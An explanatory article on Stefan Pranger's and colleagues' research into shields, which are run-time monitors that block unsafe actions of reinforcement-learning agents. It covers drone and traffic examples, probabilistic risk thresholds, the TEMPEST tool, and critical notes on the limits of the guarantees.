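# Stefan Pranger's work on shields for safe reinforcement learning

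## Pranger's research and how a shield works

Stefan Pranger is a doctoral student at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria. He works in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how systems will behave, and he mainly studies shields. A shield is a program that monitors an agent, such as the software flying a drone, and blocks actions that could lead to harm. Researchers compute a shield from a formal model of the agent's surroundings and a precise statement of what must never happen.

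Pranger joined the Trusted AI group at the university's Institute of Information Security in 2022. He had already published four papers in the field as a master's student, two of them as first author, according to his staff page (TU Graz's *Stefan Pranger*). The earliest, on improving learned controllers while they run, appeared in 2019, and both first-author papers appeared in 2021 (dblp's *Stefan Pranger*). One of the two concerns shields that adapt to their environment. The other, *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021), introduced a tool that constructs shields automatically, and Pranger is the tool's main developer. Bettina Könighofer, an assistant professor at TU Graz, and Roderick Bloem, also of TU Graz, co-wrote all four papers.

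On the same staff page, Pranger contrasts his approach with "expensive offline verification methods" and "incomplete testing strategies". Offline verification means proving, before a system runs, that it will behave correctly in every situation, which soon takes too much computation for large systems. Testing takes less work but covers only the situations that the testers try. Pranger prefers "lightweight monitors and shields", which enforce correct behaviour at run time and otherwise leave the system free to perform as well as it can. The contrast is slightly overstated, because obtaining the shield still requires an offline computation, though on a much smaller model, and Pranger has since co-written a paper on better ways to test learned agents. His published views concern shielding and related ways of checking agents, not the wider risks of AI or its governance.

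In the university news article *Artificial Intelligence* (Baustädter, 2026), Könighofer explains that a shield computes only whether the learned system's suggestion is safe, so nobody has to verify the whole system. Her group works on safety in the narrow sense, meaning that a system does no harm through its own decisions. Protection against attackers is a separate field, security.

### Learning agents and safety properties

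These agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1.

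The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent reached that state.

An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and in a physical setting some of them cause damage. Subtracting reward for unsafe actions does not rule them out, because the agent may have to take such an action before it discovers the penalty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025), a survey article that Pranger co-authored, adds that even a trained agent acting on its best knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

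Shielding separates safety from the reward. The designer writes a safety property, a formal statement that something bad never happens, and the shield enforces it regardless of the agent's goal. A property is a safety property if every violation can be detected after a finite time. "The drone never hits a building" meets this definition, and so does "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", because any failure is clear once the 30 minutes are over. "The drone eventually reaches its target" does not, because a drone that has not arrived yet may still do so later. A shield has difficulty enforcing properties of this last kind because it cannot determine when it has to intervene.

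### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields did not begin with machine learning. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed them for hardware designs too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A real controller may coordinate with other crossings, read sensors and adjust to the weather, and proving anything about all of it may be hopeless. The rules that matter are few:

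- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

The shield sits between the controller and the lamps. If an emergency vehicle is coming and the controller still signals green, the shield changes the signal to red in the same instant; it cannot halt the system or wait to see what happens next. Bloem and colleagues required the shield to be correct, meaning that the controller and shield together always obey the rules. They also required minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the output only when it must, and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a circuit that kept both roads on red forever would be a valid solution, because it satisfies all three rules. The method scales because the algorithm that builds the shield uses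 only the rules, not the controller's internal workings. The same shield therefore fits any controller for that crossing.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought shields to RL and added a model of the environment. A shield has to plan ahead because an agent's actions have delayed consequences. For example, to keep a car from going over a cliff, the shield must slow it long before the edge, while everything still looks normal.

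In their example of such planning, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save heating energy, but the shield has no information about that. The algorithm used only the facts about flow to build a game of 602 states. It then calculated that the shield must forbid opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in during the three compulsory seconds while nothing flows out. The computation took less than a second. In simulation, both shielded and unshielded agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

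Alshiekh and colleagues named the need for a model as the main downside of their method, but argued that it is unavoidable. If the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to specify which actions are safe in each state. The model can be coarse, though building it still takes skill. For a delivery drone, it can leave out the temperature and even the destination, as neither affects whether the drone hits a wall. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) cite the modelling effort and a lack of convenient software as reasons why RL researchers have so far made little use of shields.

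### Pre-shields and post-shields

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield takes the current state and gives the agent the set of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm makes the final choice of action and can compare all the safe options. However, it must accept a mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. Two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept masks. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no such version.

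A post-shield works with any learning algorithm because it only overwrites actions before they reach the environment. The designer decides what replaces an unsafe action: a fixed response such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Overwriting can interfere with learning. If the agent chooses to turn left but the shield brakes instead, an algorithm that credits the resulting reward to the left turn learns something false. Pranger and Könighofer describe this as a possible bias in the learning signal. Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action that the shield executed, and warn that constant overwriting can slow the agent's exploration.

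Alshiekh and colleagues had already compared ways of handling an action that the shield rejects. The agent can receive either a punishment for it or the reward earned by the replacement action. The agent does not reliably unlearn the unsafe choice in either case, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. In a grid of 15 by 9 cells with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. The other shielded agents learned worse paths. One small grid is weak evidence for a general method, but the result suggests that two shields enforcing the same rule can leave an agent with quite different skills.

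As long as the shield's behaviour stays fixed, the environment and the shield together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges with a shield attached. This argument doesn't apply if the shield's corrections change during training.

### The drone grid

Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone to explain how to compute a shield. The drone flies on a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and the only rule is that it must not crash into a building. Cells 5A and 5B are the unsafe states because they contain buildings. A southwest wind may push the drone off course. If the drone flies north from 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into 5B.

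For an absolute guarantee the probabilities have to go. The model now treats the wind as an opponent in a two-player game: the drone chooses a direction, and the wind then chooses among the outcomes that were possible before. This is the worst case by construction, and it has the practical merit that nobody needs to know p. In the part of the grid that the article works out, the drone can move north or east, with these results:

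| Cell | Drone's move | Cells the wind can choose between |
|---|---|---|
| 3A | north | 3B or 4B |
| 3A | east | 4A or 4B |
| 4A | north | 4B or 5B |
| 4A | east | 5A or 5B |

The algorithm works backwards from the crashes. It starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only the unsafe ones, here 5A and 5B. In each round, it adds every state where each action available to the drone could, depending on the wind, lead to a state already in the set. It stops when a round adds no new states.

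Cell 4A is added to the unsafe cells in the first round. A drone there hasn't hit anything yet, but it can only go north, where the wind can push it into 5B, or east, where it crashes whatever the wind does. This result depends on which moves the model includes. If the drone could also go west, and no gust could carry it from there into a building, 4A would be safe.

Whether 3A is safe depends on 4B. If 4B and 3B are both safe, the drone can fly north from 3A without danger, because it can only end up in one of those two cells. Flying east could take it into 4A, so the shield forbids that move, but 3A stays safe. If other buildings nearby make 4B dangerous, 3A becomes dangerous too, because the wind can push the drone from 3A into 4B whichever way it flies. The dangerous set grows outward from the buildings in this way. On the article's full grid, it grows for three rounds, which add the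 cells from which the wind can force a crash in one, two and three moves. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

The states left over at the end form what game theorists call the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every outcome the wind could cause lies in that region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, because otherwise the algorithm would have added the state to the dangerous set. So a drone that starts in the winning region always has an allowed action, and any allowed action keeps it there. Since the crash cells were in the dangerous set from the start, a drone that takes only allowed actions never reaches one, however long it flies and however badly it has learned its task. The shield is also no stricter than necessary, because every action it forbids has some outcome from which the wind could force a crash.

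The survey article, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, includes a simulation of this kind of shield, with a second drone in place of the wind. The model assumes that the second drone is trying to collide with the first. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the second drone and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's. The shielded agent never collided, during training or afterwards, and learned the delivery route in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was dodging the other drone.

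These guarantees hold only within the model. If the model omits a real building, the shield will let the drone fly into it. A shield also cannot make a camera recognise an obstacle correctly. The worst-case approach has another drawback, since it treats a gust that occurs once in a thousand flights exactly like one that occurs every day. If other aircraft may behave erratically, or a sensor may occasionally fail, the set of dangerous states can grow to include the drone's starting position, and then no shield can guarantee safety absolutely.

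## What is proved about probabilistic shields, and how TEMPEST computes them

When no shield can guarantee absolute safety, the designer can put the probabilities back into the model and accept a small risk. For example, if a sensor occasionally fails, a probabilistic shield uses an estimate of the failure rate to block only the actions that carry too much risk.

### The risk of an action

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Pranger co-wrote, define risk in two steps. The risk of a state s over h steps, written risk(s, h), is the probability of a violation within those steps if the agent behaves as safely as it can. The risk of taking action a in that state is then:

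risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum is over all next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk of an action is therefore the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities and computed with one step fewer remaining.

The algorithm works backward from the last step. An unsafe state has risk 1, and every other state has risk 0 when no steps are left. From these values the algorithm computes the risk of each action over one step and takes the lowest as the state's risk. It then uses these state risks to compute risks over two steps, and continues up to h steps. The work grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

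Suppose that a drone flying north from 4A on the grid reaches 4B with probability 0.96, and that the wind otherwise blows it into the building at 5B. If 4B itself carries no risk, flying north has a risk of 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. Flying east has a risk of 1, because it always ends in a building. Under the worst-case model, 4A was a dangerous cell. In the probabilistic model, whether a move is allowed depends on the threshold ε, the highest risk the shield accepts. With ε = 0.05 the drone may fly north, but with ε = 0.03 both moves are too risky.

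In that last case the shield needs a fallback, since the drone has to do something. The designer can fix an emergency action in advance or, as Rieder and colleagues do, let the shield allow only the least risky action, which here means flying north after all. An agent may need the fallback even if it has taken only allowed actions, because an allowed action can have an unlikely outcome that leads to a dangerous state. This cannot happen if the shield's guarantee is absolute.

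The horizon h is usually finite because rare events become almost certain in the long run. A failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step has a probability of about 2% over 20 steps, but more than 99.99% over 10,000. With an unlimited horizon, a shield for such a system would be nearly as strict as one with absolute guarantees. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. An unlimited horizon can still make sense if the agent can finish its task and stop.

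A shield with a short horizon can miss dangers that take longer to develop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested a shield that looked ten steps ahead in the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep the player from being encircled.

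### Risks that add up

The definition of risk assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action in question, which a learning agent may not do. Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with a chain of five states, S0 to S4. In each of the first four, the agent can take action A, which always leads to the next state, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. The designer wants the probability of failure over four steps to be at most 0.1. An agent meets this limit if it takes B at most once.

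Suppose the agent has reached S1 and wants to take B. The article weighs three ways of designing the shield:

1. Allow B, because the agent can still meet the limit by taking A from then on.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not already take it in S0.
3. Forbid B.

Forbidding B works on this chain because A is always available. In general, though, such a strict rule leads to states where the shield blocks every action, even though safe policies exist. The rule that accounts for the agent's past keeps the total risk within the limit, but Könighofer and colleagues reject it because such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and penalise the agent for earlier risks that turned out well. They allow B instead, which matches their principle for absolute guarantees: a shield should permit any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification.

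With ε = 0.1, the shield therefore allows B at every step. Each time, the risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is exactly the threshold. The risks nevertheless accumulate:

| Times the agent takes B | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.344 |

An agent that always takes B fails with probability 1 − 0.9^4, about 0.34, which is more than three times the limit. On a chain of 20 steps, the probability would be 0.88. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this downside. Their point about past risks is correct for an agent that has survived, since the risks it took earlier do not make the next one more dangerous. But an operator who sends a thousand drones down the four-step chain can expect to lose about 344 of them. Lowering ε does not solve the problem, because any value below 0.1 forbids B altogether, and no setting of this shield allows B exactly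 once.

Pranger and Könighofer wrote in 2026 that a shield computed by their software "provably enforces the specified safety threshold" however the environment behaves. This is true under their definitions, where the threshold applies to the risk of a single action followed by the safest possible behaviour. It does not hold for the total probability that a shielded agent causes a violation, which is what many readers will take it to mean. The two meanings coincide if ε is 0, the horizon is unlimited and the agent starts in a state from which complete safety is possible, because the shield then allows only actions without any risk, and the total risk stays at zero.

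### Shields that limit the total risk

Jansen and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that a series of bad choices may violate the safety property with high probability. They considered a stricter definition, which assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action instead of the best, but regarded such a shield as potentially too restrictive. On the chain, for example, it would block both actions in S0. Even if the agent takes A first, it could then take B three times and fail with probability 0.271, so neither action meets the limit of 0.1.

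*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such trade-off is unavoidable. Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's total risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent that already respects the limit. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models for which no shield does both.

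The proof uses an example with only five states. An agent is placed at random in a left or a right room, with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but one that would choose it in both is certain to die. When an agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, whether it is acceptable depends on what it would have done in the right room, and the shield has no information about that. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable agent that would choose it only in the left room. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action in the right room to keep the total risk within the limit, and so it interferes with the acceptable agent that would choose it only there.

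A designer can still keep the total risk within the limit by giving up some permissiveness. In the example, a shield may allow the fatal action in one of the rooms, chosen in advance. Heck and colleagues build such shields by starting with one that allows only the safest actions and then adding one permission at a time, each for a particular choice after a particular history. After each addition, an algorithm recomputes the highest total risk that any agent could cause and withdraws the permission if this risk exceeds the limit. One version of the method adds permissions between episodes while the agent is operating.

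In one simulation of power management for a battery-driven device, an unshielded agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479, well above the limit of 0.05. A standard probabilistic shield allowed all the agent's choices, so the risk stayed at 0.479. The new shield, built during operation, reduced the risk to 0.047 and still allowed 84% of the choices, compared with 77% for a shield that permitted no avoidable risk. Across the benchmarks, the standard shield often either behaved like the strictest shield or had no effect, much as it did on the chain.

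The new shields need more data and memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests, because they must distinguish histories. They still answered at least 700 queries per second on models of up to 87,000 states. For models of that size, this weakens the objection that rules based on past risks are too hard to compute, but larger models remain untested.

### How TEMPEST computes a shield

Pranger and colleagues built TEMPEST on Storm, an established probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that a model satisfies a given property. Storm already had methods for MDPs, and they added algorithms for stochastic games, in which other players make some of the choices. A designer can therefore describe the wind by probabilities and treat a second drone as an opponent in the same model.

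The user gives TEMPEST a model, a property, the type of shield and a threshold. The model is written in the language of another model checker, PRISM-games, and lists variables, such as the positions of two robots, and the probabilities of each action's effects. The property specifies what the shield must prevent and over how many steps. In one example, a pre-shield allows an action only if the probability of avoiding a crash for the next 14 steps is at least 0.9, which corresponds to a risk threshold of ε = 0.1.

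TEMPEST then uses value iteration, the round-by-round calculation described above. The calculation uses the safest action in states where the agent moves and the most harmful action in states where an opponent moves. It produces a lookup table, which for a pre-shield lists the allowed actions in each state, and for a post-shield lists the action to execute for each action the agent might choose.

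Besides the absolute threshold ε, TEMPEST offers a relative one, which blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is lower than a chosen fraction of the best action's probability in the same state. Since the best action always passes, the shield never needs a fallback. But the relative threshold doesn't limit the absolute risk. If the fraction is 0.9 and the best action in some state keeps the agent safe with probability 0.5, the shield allows any action that keeps it safe with probability at least 0.45, which means a risk of up to 0.55.

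The effect of a relative threshold also depends on whether it compares probabilities of violation or of staying safe. Jansen and colleagues compared probabilities of violation. On the chain, this probability is 0 for action A and 0.1 for action B. No multiple of 0 reaches 0.1, so their shield blocks B at every setting that blocks anything. TEMPEST compares probabilities of staying safe, so its relative threshold, with a fraction of 0.9, allows B every time.

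Pranger and colleagues tested the tool on a warehouse where a robot must avoid collisions, with a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of 0.9. The floor plans had from 2 × 3 to 20 × 3 shelves, and the models had from 5,184 to 186,624 states. With ten times as many shelves, the model was 36 times as large, because each state combines the positions of two robots.

TEMPEST can also compute an optimal-shield, a post-shield that minimises a long-run average cost instead of enforcing a limit on risk. In the warehouse, such a shield assigns a cost to waiting at a blocked corridor and makes the robot take a detour when that cost becomes too high.

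### TEMPESTPY and sound computation

TEMPEST was awkward to use for RL, because most researchers in that field work in Python and had to write their own code to read its lookup tables. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released TEMPESTPY, a Python library that connects TEMPEST to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training, and stores the results. The user then chooses ε and attaches the environment to a pre-shield or a post-shield. The user normally also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

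The same release added sound algorithms for stochastic games, which TEMPEST previously had only for MDPs. An algorithm is sound if its result comes with a guaranteed bound on the error. Such a bound is hard to get when the horizon is unlimited, because value iteration then has no natural last round. A common rule is to stop when the values barely change from one round to the next, but this can give a badly wrong result. For example, suppose that in some state the agent fails with probability one in a million at each step, reaches permanent safety with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Failure and safety are equally likely in the end, so the true risk is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from zero to only one in a million, so a program that stops when changes fall below one in 100,000 would report a risk of one in a million.

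Sound methods avoid this by also computing an upper bound and stopping only when the two bounds nearly meet. For a finite horizon, plain value iteration gives the correct answer after h iterations, apart from rounding error, so the gap did not affect the warehouse experiments. Soundness ensures that the computed risk of each action is correct, but it does not change the result on the chain, where every risk was already exact and the total still exceeded the limit.

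### Models, perception and scale

Probabilistic guarantees, like absolute ones, hold only within the model. The model's probabilities also have to be estimated, and the estimates can be wrong. If the model gives the drone at 4A a 0.96 probability of reaching 4B but the true probability is 0.90, flying north has a risk of 0.10. A shield with ε = 0.05 still allows it, because the risk in the model is 0.04. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. The resulting errors accumulate with every step, which they gave as another reason for a short horizon. Some shields can correct their model as they run, but they too depend on the model they start with.

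Perception is a separate weak point, because the shield looks up the allowed actions for whatever state it receives as input. If a vision system misses an approaching drone, the shield allows the same actions it would allow if the drone weren't there.

To reduce the modelling effort, Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments. The software automatically generates models of these environments in PRISM, a modelling language that many RL researchers do not know. Users with other problems still have to write a model themselves.

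Two of Pranger's papers seem to conflict on how large a state space shielding can handle. According to the 2025 survey, the best shielding methods can handle environments with "billions of states". In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer wrote that the methods in TEMPEST restrict shielding to small state spaces. The survey's figure refers to a later version of the paper by Jansen and colleagues, whose Pac-Man model explains the larger number. The full game has about 10^50 states, most of which differ only in which dots the player has already eaten. Without the dots, about 10^12 remain. Jansen and colleagues computed the risks for each position separately, considered only what could happen within ten steps, and treated each ghost on its own, so a single check involved about a million states rather than all 10^12. The largest maze required 269,426 checks, which took five and a half hours on one processor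 core.

Treating the ghosts separately can also make the risk look too low. If a ghost approaches from each end of a corridor, the player could escape either one alone by running away from it, so each separate risk may be zero even though the player is trapped.

TEMPEST uses explicit-state methods, which store every state individually, so its limit applies to the size of a single model. Both statements can therefore be true, but the billions depend on a problem that someone can divide by hand and on shortcuts that may weaken the guarantee. Rieder and colleagues used TEMPEST on a laptop to compute a shield with 232,216 entries for a three-lane highway in 50 seconds. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents whole sets of states by compact expressions.

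## Simulations of shields in unknown or changing environments

The shields described so far depend on a fixed model that somebody writes before the agent starts. In the slides for the talk *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer (2023) calls formal methods great for learned systems "if you have a nice model". Pranger has co-written two papers on what to do without one. One re-estimates the probabilities in a traffic model as the traffic changes, and the other builds the whole model from a learning agent's experience. Both test their methods in simulation and prove nothing about the real environment.

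### Optimal-shields for traffic lights

Avni, Bloem and colleagues, including Pranger, began the traffic work with *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games* (2019). They attached shields to traffic-light controllers trained by deep RL (RL with a neural network). A badly timed green light usually causes a delay rather than a crash, so there is no single moment at which a shield has to step in. Their optimal shield therefore balances two penalties, one based on the state of the queues and one for each command it overrides.

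If the penalty for overriding the controller is small, the shield intervenes often and makes the traffic worse, because it is a much simpler device than the trained controller. If the penalty is too large, the shield never acts. Between these extremes, the shield reduced waiting times, even in the kind of traffic the controller had trained on. In one test, the learned controller on its own got stuck on one setting and traffic in the whole city froze, which adding the shield prevented.

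Avni and colleagues compute such a shield by setting up a stochastic game in which cars arrive at random and the controller is an opponent that issues the worst possible commands. The resulting bound on the average cost holds for any controller, but only if cars arrive with the assumed probabilities. An accident that diverts traffic makes those probabilities wrong.

### Updating the model as traffic changes

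Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2021, address this problem by updating the model as the lights operate. A state of their model consists of five values: the number of cars waiting in the north, south, east and west, written n, s, e and w, and the controller's current command. The shield either passes the command on or gives the green light to the other direction. At each step it pays a cost for imbalance,

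|max(n, s) − max(e, w)|

and a fixed charge if it overrides the controller. With queues of 2, 3, 9 and 1 cars, for example, the imbalance is |3 − 9| = 6. The shield minimises the long-run average of the two costs, weighted equally.

Queues can in principle grow without limit, so the program caps each one at a cut-off to keep the model finite. With a cut-off of 3, queues of 3 and 30 cars count as the same. The program then runs a loop:

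1. It observes which state follows each state and action, and updates its estimate of the probabilities.
2. Every 500 steps, it raises the cut-off for any road whose queue has exceeded it.
3. It builds a new finite model, computes a new optimal-shield and replaces the old one.

The estimates come from counts. For each state and action, the program keeps a number α for every possible next state, and the estimated probability of that next state is its α divided by the sum of them all. After each observation, the counts change as follows:

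- α ← λα + 1 for the outcome that occurred
- α ← λα for every other outcome

The factor λ is below 1, so old observations gradually lose their influence.

In the paper's example, each of the four queues can shrink by one car, stay the same or grow by one, and the controller can issue either of two commands next. That makes 3^4 × 2 = 162 possible outcomes. All counts start at 1, so each outcome has an estimated probability of 1/162, or about 0.006. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the program observes one of the outcomes. That outcome's count becomes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, and the other 161 counts fall to 0.9. This single observation roughly doubles the outcome's estimated probability, to 1.9 / (161 × 0.9 + 1.9), or about 0.013.

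λ determines how long old observations affect the program's estimates. If the same state and action keep recurring, the sum of the counts approaches 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. In their main experiment, Pranger and colleagues used λ = 0.3, for which the sum approaches about 1.4, so the latest observation makes up 70% of the estimate. Such an estimate follows changes quickly but never settles, and they note that discounting hinders convergence unless λ approaches 1 over time.

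### Results at one junction and in Helsinki

The first simulation used a single junction. According to the text, it lasted 6,000 steps of one second each, although the table of cut-offs continues to step 7,500. Cars arrived evenly from all directions at first, but after 500 steps the east-to-west road received 65% of them. Pranger and colleagues compared the unshielded controller with three shields, whose penalties per override were 5, 7 and 9. They measured the total waiting time over the preceding 100 steps.

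Without a shield, waiting times rose sharply once the traffic shifted. All three shields reduced them by orders of magnitude, though those with higher charges took longer to start intervening. This delay arose because the cut-offs started at 3, so the imbalance in the model could not initially exceed 3, however long the real queue was. At that level, the benefit of an override rarely outweighed a charge of 9. As the cut-offs rose, the model could represent the congestion and the shields began to intervene. In the end, all three achieved the same waiting times and intervened equally often.

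The cut-offs probably contributed more to this result than the probability estimates did. For the shield with the lowest penalty for overriding, the cut-offs ended at 8, 7, 11 and 4. The resulting model has 8,640 states with two actions each, or 17,280 state-action pairs to estimate, and a run of 7,500 steps can supply observations for fewer than half of them. Changing λ also made only a minor difference to waiting times, while changing the penalty made a larger one.

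For the second simulation, the researchers used part of Helsinki's road network and a controller optimised for its normal traffic, most of which follows a highway. They blocked a section of the highway from step 1,000 to step 6,000, which forced cars onto smaller roads. Two junctions on the highway and four on side roads each had their own shield. Congestion built up without the shields, which again cut the total waiting time in the city by orders of magnitude. Computing each shield separately makes it easy to add more junctions. However, each shield minimises only the costs at its own junction, so it could push a traffic jam to the next one.

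A third test gave priority to buses without changing the controller. The model tracked how long buses had been waiting in each direction instead of how many cars there were, and the shield balanced those waiting times. Buses waited less and other traffic waited longer, and the size of these changes depended on the penalty for overriding the controller.

### Faster computation and a weaker guarantee

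Adaptive shielding needs a fast way to compute shields, because the program has to produce a new one every 500 seconds of simulated time. Pranger and colleagues compared their method with the 2019 one on a junction of four roads, with the same cut-off for each road and a time limit of 900 seconds:

| Cut-off | Controller as opponent (2019), seconds | Controller as random, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.063 |
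| 6 | 14.3 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 377 | 0.124 |
| 9 | 632 | 0.158 |
| 10 | over 900 | 0.224 |
| 30 | not computed | 15.481 |

At a cut-off of 9, the new method is 4,000 times as fast as the older one, which would not finish before the next update was due.

The gain comes from Pranger and colleagues' assumption that the controller issues its commands with certain probabilities, which the program estimates along with the traffic. This turns the game between shield and controller into an MDP, where the algorithm only has to find the shield's strategy. If the controller is treated as an opponent, the algorithm also has to find a worst-case strategy for the controller, improving the two strategies in turn. The two kinds of shield performed equally well in their comparison, but only the older one has a cost bound that holds for every controller.

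The large reductions in waiting time are also weak evidence of how much a shield would help a learned controller. The controller at the single junction gave each direction 20 seconds of green regardless of the traffic, so almost any rule that responded to the queues would have improved on it. The paper left tests with deep RL controllers to future work.

The method also puts no bound on the difference between the estimated and true probabilities, so the estimates carry no guarantee about the real environment. Each new shield is optimal for the current model, assuming that this model will hold forever. An optimal-shield minimises an average and does not forbid any state outright, so these results would not be evidence of safety even if the model were perfect.

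Replacing the shield every 500 steps while the agent is still learning also means that the convergence result in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* no longer applies, because it requires a fixed shield.

### Learning the model from experience

The traffic model had a known structure, and only its probabilities were uncertain. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) do not assume a known structure either. Their agent starts in an unknown environment. A program learns an MDP from the record of the agent's attempts, and TEMPEST uses it to compute a shield.

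The program first reduces each record to the information relevant to safety. In the experiments, this was the type of terrain under the agent and whether there was a pit next to it in each direction. The program then arranges the reduced records in a tree, where records with the same beginning share a branch, and counts how often the agent took each branch. Next, it merges points in the tree whose continuations do not differ significantly in a statistical test. The result is an MDP whose probabilities come from the counts.

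During training, this procedure treats an action that the agent has never tried as leaving the agent's situation unchanged, since otherwise the shield would block exploration. For the final shield, which stays in place after training, Tappler and colleagues recommend assuming instead that an untried action violates the safety property.

They tested the method on 24 grids with slippery cells, in three layouts of eight sizes each. The agent received 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit and lost half a point per step. After every 1,000 attempts the program learned a new model and replaced the shield, up to a total of 30,000 attempts. The shield looked only two steps ahead and used a relative threshold of 0.95. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times, with mixed results:

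- **Zigzag grids**, where the direct route runs beside pits: the shield made no difference in the three smallest. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 attempts, and unshielded ones needed about twice as many. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach it consistently after 30,000.
- **Slippery shortcuts**, where a longer route is less slippery: the shield made hardly any difference at any size.
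- **Wall grids**, where walls and pits block the shortest routes: the shield again made little difference in the three smallest. In the largest, shielded agents found a reliable route in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 attempts, while unshielded agents still failed to do so consistently after 30,000.

Tappler and colleagues found that in the wall grids the shield helped when the learned model was smaller than the grid. In the three smallest grids, the model had slightly more states than the grid had cells, so it was no more compact than the table of values the agent was learning. The shield may also have helped because its model used information about terrain and neighbouring pits, whereas the agent learned from its coordinates alone. Testing an unshielded agent with the same information would have shown how much of the benefit came from the shield.

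The paper acknowledges that the method cannot enforce absolute safety, because the agent has to experience some violations before the model can include them. The initial shield allows every action, so the agent has no protection during the first 1,000 attempts. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real drone would have to crash to supply the data. The learned model may also be wrong when data is limited, and the number of falls in the largest zigzag grid still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training.

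### Online shielding

Some environments are too large for a program to compute every risk in advance, even with a correct model. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed computing risks while the agent runs, and only for states it could reach soon. The conference version appeared in 2021, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) extended it for a journal. The idea is close to Pranger's work, but Pranger is not an author of either paper. Both are by Könighofer, Julian Rudolf, Alexander Palmisano, Martin Tappler and Bloem.

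The method computes risks in the time between decisions. A robot driving along a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. In the meantime, the program works out where the other robots could be when it arrives, builds a small MDP that covers the following h steps, and computes the risk of each possible turn. When the robot reaches the crossing, the shield blocks the turns that are too risky.

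The risk of a turn is an average over the positions that the other robots may occupy. Suppose another robot will enter the right-hand corridor with probability 0.1, and turning right would then certainly cause a collision. If there is no other danger, turning right has a risk of 0.1. Once the other robot has chosen its route, the risk is either 0 or 1, so the program recomputes the shield if there is enough time.

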